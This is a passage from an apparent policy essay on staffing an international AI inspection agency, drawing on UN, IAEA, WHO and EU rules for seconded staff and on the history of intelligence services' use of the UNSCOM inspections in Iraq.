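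Several delegates thought the loans also undermined the Secretariat's independence. Free staff remained employees of their governments, so the ban on outside instructions in Article 100 of the Charter did not bind them. Some ran units, and some had represented the Secretary-General in talks with member states. Others later moved into regular UN jobs after officials and their home governments helped them bypass the normal recruitment procedure. In the United Nations (1997) press account, Cuba's delegate went furthest, attributing the practice to states that wanted to "infiltrate the Secretariat, influence its decisions and obtain information".

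The best evidence for her suspicion came from the Secretary-General's report. The Secretariat had asked lending governments to propose candidates for vacant regular posts, and some replied that they would rather lend people free. This would cost them more, because all members share the cost of a regular post. These governments may have wanted control, but they would also have given this answer if they wanted their people back, as an army would after training a logistics officer for fifteen years.

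The American delegate conceded that international civil servants sometimes reported to people on loan, and that staff rules did not cover those on loan. He proposed to fix this with better management and said the United States could not join a consensus on the stricter proposals before the committee.

The UN General Assembly adopted a compromise without a vote on 15 September 1997. Its resolution 51/243, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), allowed type II staff only for very specialised work that nobody in the organisation could do, once a budget existed, and for urgent temporary help with a new or expanded mandate. Saving money was no longer an acceptable reason. Type II staff had to meet the standards of Article 100 and carry the same duties as regular staff, and the Secretariat had to tell all member states when it needed them. The Secretary-General had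 to phase out all other type II staff and report every quarter.

The number of type II staff fell quickly, from 442 to 182 on 30 June 1998 and 134 three months later, according to a later United Nations report. These figures are not directly comparable, because the rules changed who was counted. The UN manual's definition, in *Gratis Personnel Type II*, excludes people supplied under the UNSCOM arrangement that the Secretary-General reported to the Security Council on 18 April 1991. Without UNSCOM's 112 people the starting figure is 330, so the number still more than halved. The reform did not cover UNSCOM, whose borrowed staff had access to the most sensitive sites.

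Two further restrictions would suit an AI agency. *Restrictions on use*, a page of the same manual, bars free staff from supervising UN staff in their official duties, apart from those who directly support a borrowed manager. It also bars free staff from applying for a UN post until six months after their loan ends, and the head of a department cannot waive this. Without that wait, a government could place its candidate free of charge and rely on familiarity to help them get the post. Outside scrutiny became less frequent when a later UN General Assembly resolution asked for reports every two years. These had to list each person's nationality, department, functions and length of service, which an outsider needs to spot a unit that one country has filled.

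### Cost-free experts at the IAEA

The IAEA still borrows staff, but on tighter terms. The IAEA's *Cost-Free Experts* (2019) describes three types. Type A experts join the staff, pledge not to take outside instructions and receive an IAEA salary funded entirely by the donor state. Donors pay type B experts directly. Type C, in which the cost is split, is for experts from developing countries whose currency is not convertible. Types B and C work under special service agreements for at most three years, while type A experts can stay until their total IAEA service, of any kind, reaches seven years.

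Type A cost-free experts at the IAEA may not manage, supervise, represent the agency, make policy or take decisions. Among cost-free experts, only type A can see "Safeguards Confidential" information, which includes what inspectors learn inside nuclear plants. The Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support's *Cost-Free Experts* (2004) sets the rules for the US programme that supports IAEA inspections. It bars cost-free experts from being inspectors but allows them to go along on inspections as technical experts.

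That last line would be hard to maintain in AI inspections. A nuclear inspector can often count or weigh the material herself, with an instrument specialist to help. If an AI inspector cannot follow the training code, the finding rests on the specialist's judgement, even if the inspector signs it. So a ban on borrowed inspectors would also have to cover anyone on loan whose analysis the inspector could not check.

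The sponsor keeps a good deal of influence even over type A experts. Donor countries choose at least three candidates for each position, and the IAEA picks among them, according to its *Cost-free experts* web page and 2019 leaflet. Donors also decide which requests to fund, and the American programme prefers technical work and discourages requests for administrators. Extensions need the donor's agreement. The Americans want the request at least eight months before the contract ends, so an expert on a two-year contract spends her last eight months knowing that a government office is considering whether to extend it.

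The IAEA also sends the American programme a quarterly report on each expert's tasks. A sponsor reasonably wants to know what its money buys, and a report about instrument software is harmless. But if an expert at an AI agency were studying how companies hide forbidden training, even a list of tasks would reveal where inspectors were looking.

Between 1977 and 2004 the American programme sponsored more than 170 experts at the IAEA, with a peak of 28 at once. It cut the number in 1995 because its future funding was uncertain, and later settled on 12 to 15. The IAEA could therefore lose experts even if nobody disapproved of its work. An AI agency that relied on borrowed specialists for its core technical judgements would be just as exposed to one country's budget.

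### Yakimetz: a loan that went wrong

Soviet citizens on the UN staff usually came on loan from their government. The International Court of Justice's *Reading of the Advisory Opinion* (1987) recounts the case of one of them, Vladimir Yakimetz, who worked for the UN from 1969 to 1974 and returned in 1977 on a five-year contract. The UN extended the contract by a year, to 26 December 1983, and in early 1983 asked whether he could accept another extension. On 9 February he applied for asylum in the United States, and the next day he told the Soviet mission that he was resigning from all his government positions.

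The UN barred him from its headquarters for the rest of his contract. In October he asked for an extension or, preferably, a career post. A General Assembly resolution entitled staff with five years of good service to "every reasonable consideration" for a career post, and his performance ratings were excellent. The UN refused, explaining in a letter of 21 December that his case differed from most because his contract was based on a secondment. In January the *New York Times* quoted the Secretary-General's executive assistant as saying that an extension had needed Soviet consent, which the Soviets had refused. An Under-Secretary-General later wrote to the newspaper that a person on loan goes home unless his government agrees otherwise.

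Yakimetz lost before the UN's tribunal in June 1984. The judges found that renewing a secondment contract required the government's consent. They saw no legal bar to a new career appointment, but accepted the Secretary-General's statement that he had given it reasonable consideration. On 27 May 1987 the International Court of Justice upheld the judgment by eleven votes to three (*Application for Review of Judgement No. 333*). The majority held that its task was to look for errors of law about the Charter, not to retry the case.

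In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1987), the American judge, one of three dissenters, found no evidence that the Secretary-General had considered Yakimetz for a career post. The December letter ruled one out because he was on loan. Schwebel asked how the UN could have been considering him for a permanent job while barring him from its cafeteria, and noted that his formal application in January 1984 never received a reply. In Schwebel's view, the Secretary-General had given Soviet consent decisive weight, and so had handed a government a decision that Article 100 reserves for the organisation. The British judge, Robert Jennings, objected that courts cannot control administrators if they accept an administrator's word without proof.

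The dissenters are more persuasive on the facts, because the UN gave the loan as the reason in its letter explaining its refusal to Yakimetz. Even the majority's reading helps a future agency, because under it the organisation may still hire the person afresh after a lender's refusal ends the loan.

A later case ended differently. In 1984 the UN hired three Chinese interpreters who had just finished a UN training course in Beijing, on five-year contracts marked "on secondment" from their government. In 1989 their department recommended them for career-track posts. Knox lists the arguments against this, including concerns about the Chinese government's confidence in the interpreting and about disrupting the rotation of staff back to China. All three received career appointments. They had come straight from a course, so it is hard to see what government job they could have returned to. Knox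 says the UN usually recorded a government secondment with only a note on the letter of appointment, and he calls the Yakimetz opinion "poorly reasoned".

An AI agency should set out the lender's rights in a signed agreement and give a borrowed expert a way to stay if the lender retaliates against her. Letting her stay conflicts with the UN's six-month wait, which stops lenders from planting staff but would also have shut out a borrowed officer in Yakimetz's position. The wait should therefore be waived when an outside panel finds that the lender has punished someone for her work at the agency.

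### Loans from companies

The World Health Organization (WHO), which writes health standards that affect the sales of drug and food companies, refuses to borrow staff from private companies. In *WHO*, a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, Gopakumar (2016) wrote that member states agreed on the ban in April 2016 during talks on a framework for dealing with outside bodies. The framework became policy the following month.

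The ban does not cover charities, foundations and universities. Under WHO's staff manual, they may lend someone for up to two years, while governments may lend for up to five. No borrowed person may manage or supervise staff, hold a post responsible for approving WHO's norms and standards, or act as a contact person for her home employer. Each signs a declaration of interests, whatever her grade. WHO lists loans from charities, foundations and universities in a public register and justifies them in its annual report. It does not accept a country's nationals on loan for work in that country. An AI agency could similarly keep a borrowed engineer away from labs based in the country that lent her.

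The exemption soon caused a dispute. In May 2017, Gopakumar (2017) reported in *WHO* that the WHO secretariat had proposed placing people from such organisations in sensitive posts. According to the trade publication IP-Watch (2017), some countries questioned the principles for these secondments and were told that WHO would merely record their comments. The exemption would matter more in AI, since a lab can fund a research institute or have a nonprofit arm, as OpenAI does. A rule against secondments from companies would need to cover bodies that a lab controls or largely funds.

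The European Commission came to a similar position after it had taken some experts on loan from industry and campaigners for lobbying transparency had objected. Its November 2008 rules limited such loans to people from public administrations and international organisations, with exceptions for universities and research bodies that do not distribute profits. Company experts can still advise the Commission from outside, where it is clear whom they work for.

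National AI institutes mostly inherit their government's civil service rules. The American institute belongs to a federal agency that can borrow people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act from state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofits, but not from profit-making companies. A loan lasts up to two years and can be extended for two more, and federal conflict-of-interest law applies throughout. Britain is more permissive. Its institute is part of a government department, and departments may take people on secondment from private companies. They then rely on the ordinary duties of civil servants, including the declaration of interests, to guard against conflicts. Neither country wrote its rules for secondees who test their home employer's models.

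### Does loyalty follow the salary?

The most direct research concerns officials whom national governments lend to the European Commission. For a 2008 article in *Governance*, Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol surveyed and interviewed current and former secondees. They found that the secondees did not act chiefly as their governments' agents, and that their behaviour mainly reflected the department they worked in, their professional expertise and, to some extent, the Commission's common interest. The Commission's influence on them largely faded after they went home.

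This evidence supports using seconded staff, but it is self-reported, and an official who favoured her ministry would have reason to hide it or might not know it. Most Commission files also matter only moderately to any one ministry. Officials whose findings could halt a company's most expensive training run would face a different sort of pressure, and there is no comparable survey of people in that position.

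Studies of outcomes avoid the problem of self-reporting, though the best-known one concerns political appointees rather than seconded staff. Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider (2018) studied the European commissioners for agriculture, who control a large fund. While a country's national held the post, that country's share of the whole EU budget rose by about one percentage point, or roughly €850 million a year. Commissioners also promise independence, but they are nominated by a government and often return to national politics, so their position closely resembles a secondment. The result does not show that anyone gave them instructions, and the increase could have occurred simply because they knew their own country's farmers best.

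Together, these findings suggest that daily work shapes seconded staff more than critics of secondment expect, and that their home ties show when they have discretion over money or rules. That fits the limits at the IAEA and WHO, which let seconded staff do technical work but keep them out of decisions. The findings also suggest that an agency should worry about what an expert does in the months before and after she returns home.

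### The case for borrowing

The strongest argument for loaned staff at the UN was speed. The American delegate said the UN's normal hiring process would never have filled the loaned posts in time, which could have put missions in jeopardy. Speaking for the European Union, the Dutch delegate said that prosecutors at the war crimes tribunals, where regular recruitment had been slow, could not have achieved their results without seconded investigators and lawyers. An AI agency would start in the same position, with a mandate but no staff, while companies were already training the models it was supposed to inspect.

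The other serious argument for secondment is that it brings in current skills. Peacekeeping staff valued expertise that, in the American delegate's words, "only experienced, currently serving military officers could provide". AI skills probably go out of date faster than military ones, so a regular supply of recent lab staff would justify taking some real risks.

Low cost is a weaker argument for borrowing staff than it seems. Pakistan's delegate, citing the Secretary-General's report, noted that the UN was still bearing 33 per cent of the cost of its free military officers. It also spent a one-time $1.58 million and a further $2.21 million every year on administrative support for them. When WHO pays a borrowed person itself, it now charges the lender an extra 13 per cent. The United States had resisted a charge at the same rate in 1997, calling it unrealistic. Lenders also benefit. The American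 delegate said approvingly that returning staff brought their governments insight into the UN. An AI lab would value such insight even more.

In 1997, both sides spoke favorably of one alternative, the trust fund. Pakistan wanted funds that the Secretary-General could use to recruit people in the ordinary way. The American delegate cited an existing fund for a rapidly deployable mission headquarters as one way to get specific expertise. A trust fund lets the agency accept a donor's money without letting the donor choose whom it hires, provided that donors cannot earmark their payments. The knowledge of a serving officer or engineer hired this way would not stay current for long, but the agency could hire such people one after another.

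### One engineer under four contracts

Suppose an engineer earns $600,000 a year at a frontier lab, including shares, and would earn $150,000 on the agency's pay scale. (Both figures are invented.) She joins the agency for two years to help decide which training methods stay on its permitted list. In month 14 she concludes that one method, used by her lab and two rivals, should be removed. Barring her from inspections of her own lab would not help, because the question concerns all three companies.

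**Transfer with a right to return.** She has given up $450,000 a year, which few engineers would do. In exchange, the lab does not review her work, pay her or recall her. The lab can still influence her through the job it promised, so the promise should set her grade and pay and entitle her to compensation if the lab breaks it.

Under a **reimbursed loan**, the lab still pays her $600,000. If the agency refunds only what its own scale allows, the lab is donating three quarters of her pay and the loan is only partly reimbursed. A full refund would cost the agency four times what it pays a colleague on its own scale. The lab also writes her annual review. Without mentioning the method, it can call her back for an urgent project in the week she drafts her advice, on whatever notice the agreement allows.

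If she is a **cost-free expert**, her government gives the agency $150,000 a year and she becomes an agency employee. Under IAEA rules she could analyse the method, but a regular staff official would have to make the decision. Under the American timetable, the agency would request her extension by month 16, two months after her conclusion. Her government could decline because it regarded her lab as a national asset, and nobody could prove that was the reason.

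If she joins as free government staff, her government must first hire her, at least on paper, because WHO's rule would stop the lab from supplying her directly. Her government then pays her, promotes her and can bring her home. Under present UN practice, specialists lent for free stay for up to a year, so she would leave before reaching her conclusion and take what she had learned about the two rivals with her.

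For this work the transfer is clearly the safest option, and its main problem is the pay cut. A trust fund could make up the difference. Topping up the pay of 50 such engineers would cost $22.5 million a year, more than twice the American AI institute's 2024/25 budget, and they would earn four times as much as the officials who supervise them. A smaller top-up would attract fewer applicants, but the agency would at least choose them. Governments could pay into the fund, or a treaty could require labs to pay a fee whether or not the agency hired any of their staff.

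## How intelligence services used the United Nations inspectors in Iraq

UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, let governments choose most of its inspectors, and some came from intelligence services. The UN's 1997 limits on staff lent for free by governments did not cover it. In January 1999 American officials admitted that their government had kept some of the intelligence gathered in an operation that UNSCOM had started. Two months later, unnamed officials said that American agencies had run a second operation inside UNSCOM without telling its chairman. UNSCOM had left Iraq by then, and it never returned.

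### Inspectors on request

Security Council resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, created UNSCOM after the Gulf War to supervise the elimination of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to work with the IAEA on the nuclear programme. Economic sanctions would stay in place until Iraq had given up the weapons, so the inspectors' findings affected the whole country's trade. Jacobs, a former chief inspector, points out in *UNSCOM* (1999) that no international agency had previously tried to disarm a state against its will.

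UNSCOM answered to the Security Council. The UN Secretary-General had no operational oversight of it, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999), a statement from Kofi Annan's spokesman. An executive chairman ran it day to day, first the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus and, from 1997, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler. Charles Duelfer, an American, was deputy to both.

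According to Jacobs, UNSCOM's permanent staff in New York set an inspection's objectives and worked out which skills the team needed. For one large drug factory, these included plant design, pharmacology, translation and the ability to search the factory's computer files quickly. UNSCOM sent the list to the New York missions of supportive countries, which passed it to their foreign ministries to choose the people. UNSCOM rarely asked for anyone by name, except as chief or deputy chief inspector. When team members introduced themselves, Jacobs did not make them say where they normally worked, and several chose not to, mostly technicians, translators and logistics staff.

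This indifference was arguably justified because, as Jacobs argues, many of the skills UNSCOM needed, such as reading photographs from spy planes, exist mainly in intelligence services.

One of the recruits was Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer. He joined in September 1991 to help build UNSCOM's Information Assessment Unit, as he explains in the FRONTLINE interview *What UNSCOM Achieved*. He thought a CIA officer could serve on a team as long as the officer worked for Ekéus while there. Ekéus told the *Boston Globe* that inspectors also signed a contract never to reveal what they found to their governments or the public (Lynch 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*).

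### Why UNSCOM went looking for intelligence

Iraq hid its weapons from the start. FRONTLINE's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), a television documentary, recounts how the American inspector David Kay and his team arrived unannounced at a military base in 1991. The commander kept them at the gate while trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment left by the back. That September, Kay's team found documents on Iraq's bomb programme in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for four days, until the United States threatened to use force. Kay later said he would have found nothing without satellite photographs and other intelligence.

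The Security Council's support weakened within a year or so. In July 1992 inspectors surrounded the agriculture ministry because they had good information that it held an archive of weapons documents. Officials refused them entry, crowds pelted their cars, and someone tried to stab an inspector through a window. The Council did nothing, according to Ritter, and the team withdrew. When inspectors finally got in weeks later, they found empty rooms. Ritter believes this was when UNSCOM had to change its methods.

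In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, a general and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. He told UNSCOM about weapons programmes it had missed and about the Special Security Organization, which he had commanded and which concealed them. The same organisation guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors tracking the weapons also had to track his bodyguards, and what they learned was useful to a government that wanted to remove him. An AI inspector in a military data centre would likewise gather information that was useful to the host country's adversaries.

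### Three operations under one name

Newspapers and magazines gave conflicting accounts of the spying when the story broke. According to Vest and Madsen (1999), the *New York Times* reported that a single CIA officer installed equipment in March 1998, while *Time* described several military intelligence officers at work throughout that year. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote of one device from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Some of the confusion arose because the reports treated three activities as one.

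| Activity | Who ran it | What UNSCOM's chairmen knew | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence given to UNSCOM, from 1991 | Governments, at UNSCOM's request | They asked for it | American officials, Ekéus and Butler all confirmed it |
| Interception that UNSCOM began in 1996 | UNSCOM with foreign help, then the United States from March 1998 | Ekéus approved it, and Butler received part of the results | American officials confirmed it; the reasons for the takeover remain in dispute |
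| Separate American eavesdropping, from about 1996 | American agencies alone | Nothing, by their own account | It rests on unnamed officials and on documents; the US government neither confirmed nor denied it |

### The help that UNSCOM asked for

The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane, which flew under the UN flag on routes that UNSCOM planned. Experts on loan from governments studied the photographs in New York. In an interview with Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, Butler said that about 40 states had given legitimate help. He stressed that the Council's resolutions required every member state to assist, including by sharing relevant information, and American officials made the same argument. Russia, later UNSCOM's fiercest critic, had sent a senior KGB officer, according to TIME.

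Ritter thought the CIA was giving UNSCOM too little help with the U-2 pictures. With Ekéus's permission, he took them to Israel, where analysts could add what they knew about a building or the people who worked in it. He says the US government approved each request in writing. Israel benefited by seeing American imagery. The arrangement started in July 1995, and Ritter credits it with keeping inspections going that year. It made UNSCOM less dependent on Washington, but it also secretly tied UNSCOM to a country that Iraq regarded as an enemy.

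The CIA also supplied people. Ritter's book *Endgame* dates the agency's active part in inspections to 1992, according to Shenon's (1999) *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years*, which drew on the book's proofs. Ritter and a senior CIA officer, whom he calls "Moe Dobbs", planned some of the largest missions. Dobbs's men drove vehicles, ran communications and organised supplies. In June 1996, nine CIA paramilitary officers joined an inspection of Republican Guard compounds. A coup against Saddam Hussein failed that month, and some of the plotters belonged to the units that UNSCOM was trying to inspect.

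American officials acknowledged supplying CIA specialists to the teams. The early date and the number nine come from Ritter, and the link with the coup is his speculation. He admitted that he had no proof, only "a strong set of coincidences". Ritter says Iraqi intelligence had penetrated the plot months before, and that an Iraqi told him UNSCOM was being used to support it. The coincidence did damage even if the inspection had nothing to do with the coup, because an official in Baghdad who knew about both the plot and the CIA men could reasonably have reached the same conclusion.

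### The interception that UNSCOM began

In 1995 Ritter proposed that inspectors eavesdrop on the Iraqi units that were moving the weapons. Ekéus approved the plan, and inspectors began in early 1996 with equipment they carried. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. The results came back too late to help with an inspection already under way, but they taught UNSCOM how Iraq hid things. Ekéus said he told Security Council members in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information about Saddam Hussein's movements.

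UNSCOM could collect the material but could not decode or translate it, so it depended on its helpers from the start. In September 1996 Ekéus complained in a memo to the CIA's director, John Deutch, that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions since January but had not received the data. Gellman (1999) quoted the memo in the *Washington Post* on 6 January 1999 and presented it as evidence that UNSCOM had helped gather intelligence as well as receiving it. The memo also shows that UNSCOM's loss of control began well before the American takeover.

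In March 1998 the United States replaced the inspectors' equipment with its own and sent the intelligence it collected to the NSA. American officials confirmed this to Lippman and Gellman. They also confirmed that Washington gave UNSCOM what it judged relevant and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise the Iraqi government, though they said this material had turned out to be of little use.

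Accounts differ on why the United States took over, though each could be partly true. Ritter says it pressed Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it could control the results. American officials say Ekéus and Butler feared for inspectors' lives if Iraq discovered what they were carrying. TIME's sources agreed about the danger and added that the British had tired of sifting recordings that were 99 per cent useless.

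Butler's role in the takeover is also disputed. Ritter told the *Globe* that Butler had approved it, but Butler called the charge "completely false". He may have been denying only that he had ever let Washington use UNSCOM for its own purposes, since American officials said clearly that they took control and that he received some of the results.

Ritter and the officials also disagreed over what UNSCOM got in return. Ritter said that by the time he resigned in August 1998, Washington had not briefed UNSCOM once. The officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. UNSCOM could not check, and at one point its staff grew so suspicious that American officials invited them to NSA headquarters to see the raw material. Butler later said that UNSCOM's use of national intelligence shrank under him. His statement could be true of the help UNSCOM received even if the United States was collecting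 more than before.

### The operation Washington hid from UNSCOM's chairmen

From 1993 UNSCOM used cameras to watch Iraqi arms plants and research sites, eventually covering more than 300 of them. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, a new system sent the pictures to Baghdad, where inspectors could see them almost immediately. Technicians from the United States built and maintained the new system.

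Gellman (*Washington Post*, 2 March 1999) reported that these technicians were intelligence operatives. According to anonymous US government employees and documents describing the operation, the technicians had hidden equipment in the system to eavesdrop on the routine communications of Iraqi army commanders. These communications were valuable to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. One inspector said that UNSCOM had no interest in the troop rotation policy of an Iraqi army corps.

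An American official told Gellman that Washington wanted its own access to Iraqi military communications because an international inspectorate might not keep working in the same way. Officials had considered the danger of discrediting arms inspection but wrongly judged discovery unlikely. UNSCOM's own technicians noticed signals they could not explain, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad told Tehran that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. British intelligence intercepted his message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, reportedly without getting an explanation.

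Gellman's sources said that the United States did not tell Ekéus or Butler, but that the CIA did notify Duelfer so that headquarters staff would not interfere. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls over several days.

Ekéus first said, "I think it can't be true". Butler's spokesman said he had no knowledge of the matter, but associates reported Butler saying in private that, if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers". By April Ekéus was calling the operation a "fatal lack of judgment" in the FRONTLINE documentary, and in July Butler told Scoblic that people had "credibly argued" that someone had piggybacked on UNSCOM. Neither man claimed any new first-hand knowledge, so their change of tone does not corroborate the story.

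Governments often refuse to discuss intelligence, but the American government denied espionage inside UNSCOM until it was asked about the hidden equipment. On 7 January a high-ranking official told reporters that everyone the United States placed on UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM. As late as 23 February a State Department spokesman dismissed charges of American spying there as material for Iraqi propaganda. When Gellman asked about the equipment, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat the denials. James Rubin of the State Department would neither confirm nor deny any espionage, and said that nobody should treat UNSCOM as a precedent for other arms control work.

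### Who talked, and why

The disclosures began in October 1998, when the *Washington Post* reported that UNSCOM was combining surprise inspections with American intelligence. The newspaper left out operational details at the US government's request. Gellman's article and Lynch's in the *Boston Globe* both appeared on 6 January 1999. Gellman relied on unnamed confidants of Annan, who said the Secretary-General had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped the United States spy. Lynch relied on American and UN sources and on Ritter, who spoke under his own name.

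Annan's spokesman replied the same day that the Secretary-General had only rumours. But one adviser had told Gellman that Annan would like the press to report the matter and "let the chips fall where they may". American officials accused Annan's staff of leaking in order to get rid of Butler, whom Iraq, Russia and China disliked. Accounts also differ about the telephone call between Annan and Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State. Rubin said that Annan rang her to support Butler (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). An American official said that she rang Annan and "read him the riot act" (Lynch, 1999, *US Spying Goals in Iraq Called Difficult*).

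Butler responded to the January reports by insisting that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody". Rubin denied that the United States had worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". That wording did not rule out collecting information for another purpose and then using it against the regime. Within a day American officials had confirmed the interception, so that part of the leakers' story was accurate, whatever their motives. Lippman and Gellman pointed out that until then officials had denied any American use of intelligence gathered in connection with UNSCOM.

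Ritter also had a grievance. He says he meant to keep the intelligence work secret and spoke out only after the Pentagon revealed that the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel. Butler accused him of describing meetings that never took place, and Kay doubted his account of events. Ritter's claims are more reliable where American officials confirmed them than where he inferred a motive.

His most serious inference, which remains unconfirmed, was that the United States used his team's findings to choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998. He pointed to a barracks in Tikrit, where bombs hit the quarters of the commander and of Saddam Hussein's bodyguards, and said only his inspectors could have known the layout. Butler strongly doubted that the Pentagon would depend on any one source. The officials who spoke to TIME conceded that the interception could have provided details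 about possible targets but described the help as moderate.

In July 2002 Ekéus publicly accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002). He said the Americans had tried to learn how Iraq's security services were organised and where Saddam Hussein was. The accusation was stronger than anything he had said in 1999, but it did not settle whether the hidden equipment existed. That year the media-watch group FAIR complained that newspapers that had helped expose the spying were now reporting it as only an Iraqi accusation.

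### What ended UNSCOM

Iraq banned weapons inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 16 December. The same day, the United States and Britain began four days of bombing without the Council's approval. Iraq then refused to discuss the inspectors' return until the Council lifted sanctions. The January reports came about three weeks after the withdrawal, so they cannot have caused it.

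The Security Council could still have insisted on UNSCOM's return, but it had been divided for years. Butler told Scoblic that Russia, China and France, which all had vetoes, wanted to end the crisis, as did Malaysia. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands held out for full disarmament, and most of the other members wanted a diplomatic way out. Butler concluded that UNSCOM was still the best instrument for disarming Iraq but had lost the Council's political support.

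Opinions differ on how much the scandal contributed to UNSCOM's end. Vest and Madsen thought the revelations finally ended it. Kay blamed Iraqi behaviour above all, but he also thought Ritter's disclosures had led to "the effective end" of UNSCOM. Ritter argued that Iraq had obstructed inspectors for eight years without destroying UNSCOM, so something else must have changed. He blamed Butler for letting Washington make the decisions, and the Clinton administration for deciding that sanctions would stay whether or not Iraq disarmed. He discounted the Council's failure to enforce its own resolutions because that too had gone on for years, although the Council had grown more divided during Butler's tenure.

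The bombing and Iraq's refusal probably ended the inspections, and the split in the Council kept them from resuming. The scandal made it much harder to send the same organisation back. IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999) reported that diplomats regarded the claims about the CIA and the 1996 coup as a crippling blow, and that many doubted the inspectors could return without a new mandate. The Irish Times' *UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges* quoted an Iraqi ambassador as saying the reports proved that "Iraq's grievances were justified". Butler was in trouble with the Council before the stories appeared. He announced on 4 February that he would not seek another term, and he left on 30 June.

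The spying may have done harm before anyone exposed it, by giving Iraqi officials good reason to distrust the inspectors. But it does not explain why Iraq began hiding its weapons. Ritter dates Iraq's plans to hide them to April 1991, the month the Council created UNSCOM.

The damage also affected people who had done nothing wrong. In January 2000 Annan nominated Ekéus, who had condemned the secret operation on television nine months earlier, to lead the successor body. The United States strongly supported him, but the Council did not approve him. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Russia objected that Baghdad would not accept him and suggested that his links to UNSCOM made him a poor candidate.

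### The staffing faults

A UN panel on Iraqi disarmament concluded on 27 March 1999 that future monitoring should be, if anything, more intrusive. It also recommended using UN employees rather than experts on loan as inspectors wherever possible, according to Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Eleven of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM, so this recommendation had support from people who had worked with experts on loan.

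UNSCOM let governments choose its inspectors and did not require them to name their employers. Its chairman could not keep intelligence officers away from a sensitive site if nobody had recorded who they worked for. Some experts may have had good reasons to hide their employer from Iraq, but those reasons did not justify hiding it from the chairman.

Home employers also kept some control over the people they lent. The Pentagon paid Ritter throughout his time at UNSCOM and later argued that his contract required him to submit anything he wrote about his UN work for a security review. Ritter and his lawyer replied that the contract had expired. Governments could also recall the staff they lent. Colonel James Moore, an American air force officer and UNSCOM's director of operations, clashed repeatedly with the engineer who designed the camera system, because the engineer told UNSCOM so little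 about his work. Washington eventually recalled Moore, according to Gellman.

The secrecy pledge had little force. The official who told reporters on 7 January that Americans on the teams did not report separately also said that their government debriefed them afterwards, "of course". Butler said he was "perfectly aware" that some of his staff were passing reports to their home governments, and that he meant countries other than the United States. He called this a low level of malfeasance, named nobody and mentioned no punishment. An AI company would object more strongly if an agency's staff passed its secrets to a rival's government.

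UNSCOM relied on one government for both the equipment and the technicians who maintained it. Ekéus doubted the story about the cameras because, he said, Iraqi counterintelligence was always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything that did not belong there. He was in effect counting on Iraq to check the inspectors' equipment. UNSCOM needed technicians of its own, or from a country other than the supplier, who could open the equipment and understand what they found.

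A member state decided which of UNSCOM's staff could see the results of an operation that UNSCOM had started. The United States restricted the intercepts to Butler and Duelfer and excluded Ritter, who had conceived the operation. Officials cited his marriage to a Russian and the investigation into whether he had given Israel classified information. These were legitimate concerns for a government protecting its own secrets, but UNSCOM could not make its own decision about Ritter because the material no longer belonged to it.

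UNSCOM's second-highest official, Duelfer, was from the United States, which supplied most of the intelligence, and staff had no independent place to report suspicions about that country. Ritter says he once came across what looked to him like American intelligence-gathering under UNSCOM's name, which he believed Ekéus had not approved. He took his concerns to Duelfer. By Ritter's account, Duelfer said he could not discuss it and warned him that further digging could bring trouble with the FBI. Ritter handed over a page-and-a-half memo and never went to Ekéus. He told FRONTLINE, "But I'm American, above all else", and conceded that not going to Ekéus might have been cowardly. He also allowed that he might have misread what he saw, which Ekéus could have checked if the memo had reached him.

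Finally, no outsider had the authority to establish the facts. Annan said he did not oversee UNSCOM, and two of his senior aides could only make informal enquiries. Butler and an American official told them they knew of no eavesdropping. The Council could have ordered an investigation, but its members already disagreed on almost everything about Iraq. The allegations were left unresolved, so anyone could still use them. In September 2002 Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the UN about UNSCOM's espionage and cited Ekéus's own interview, according to Scoop's *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (2002).

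## Rules for intelligence and security staff after the Iraq inspections

On 17 December 1999 the Security Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was 11 to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (Disarmament Diplomacy's *A Year After US-UK Bombing of Iraq, Security Council Adopts New Resolution*, 1999). Britain's public inquiry into the Iraq war later attributed the change to allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that Western agencies had used it to spy (Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*). Iraq did not accept the resolution, and UNMOVIC spent almost three years preparing for inspections that it could not carry out.

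### What UNMOVIC changed

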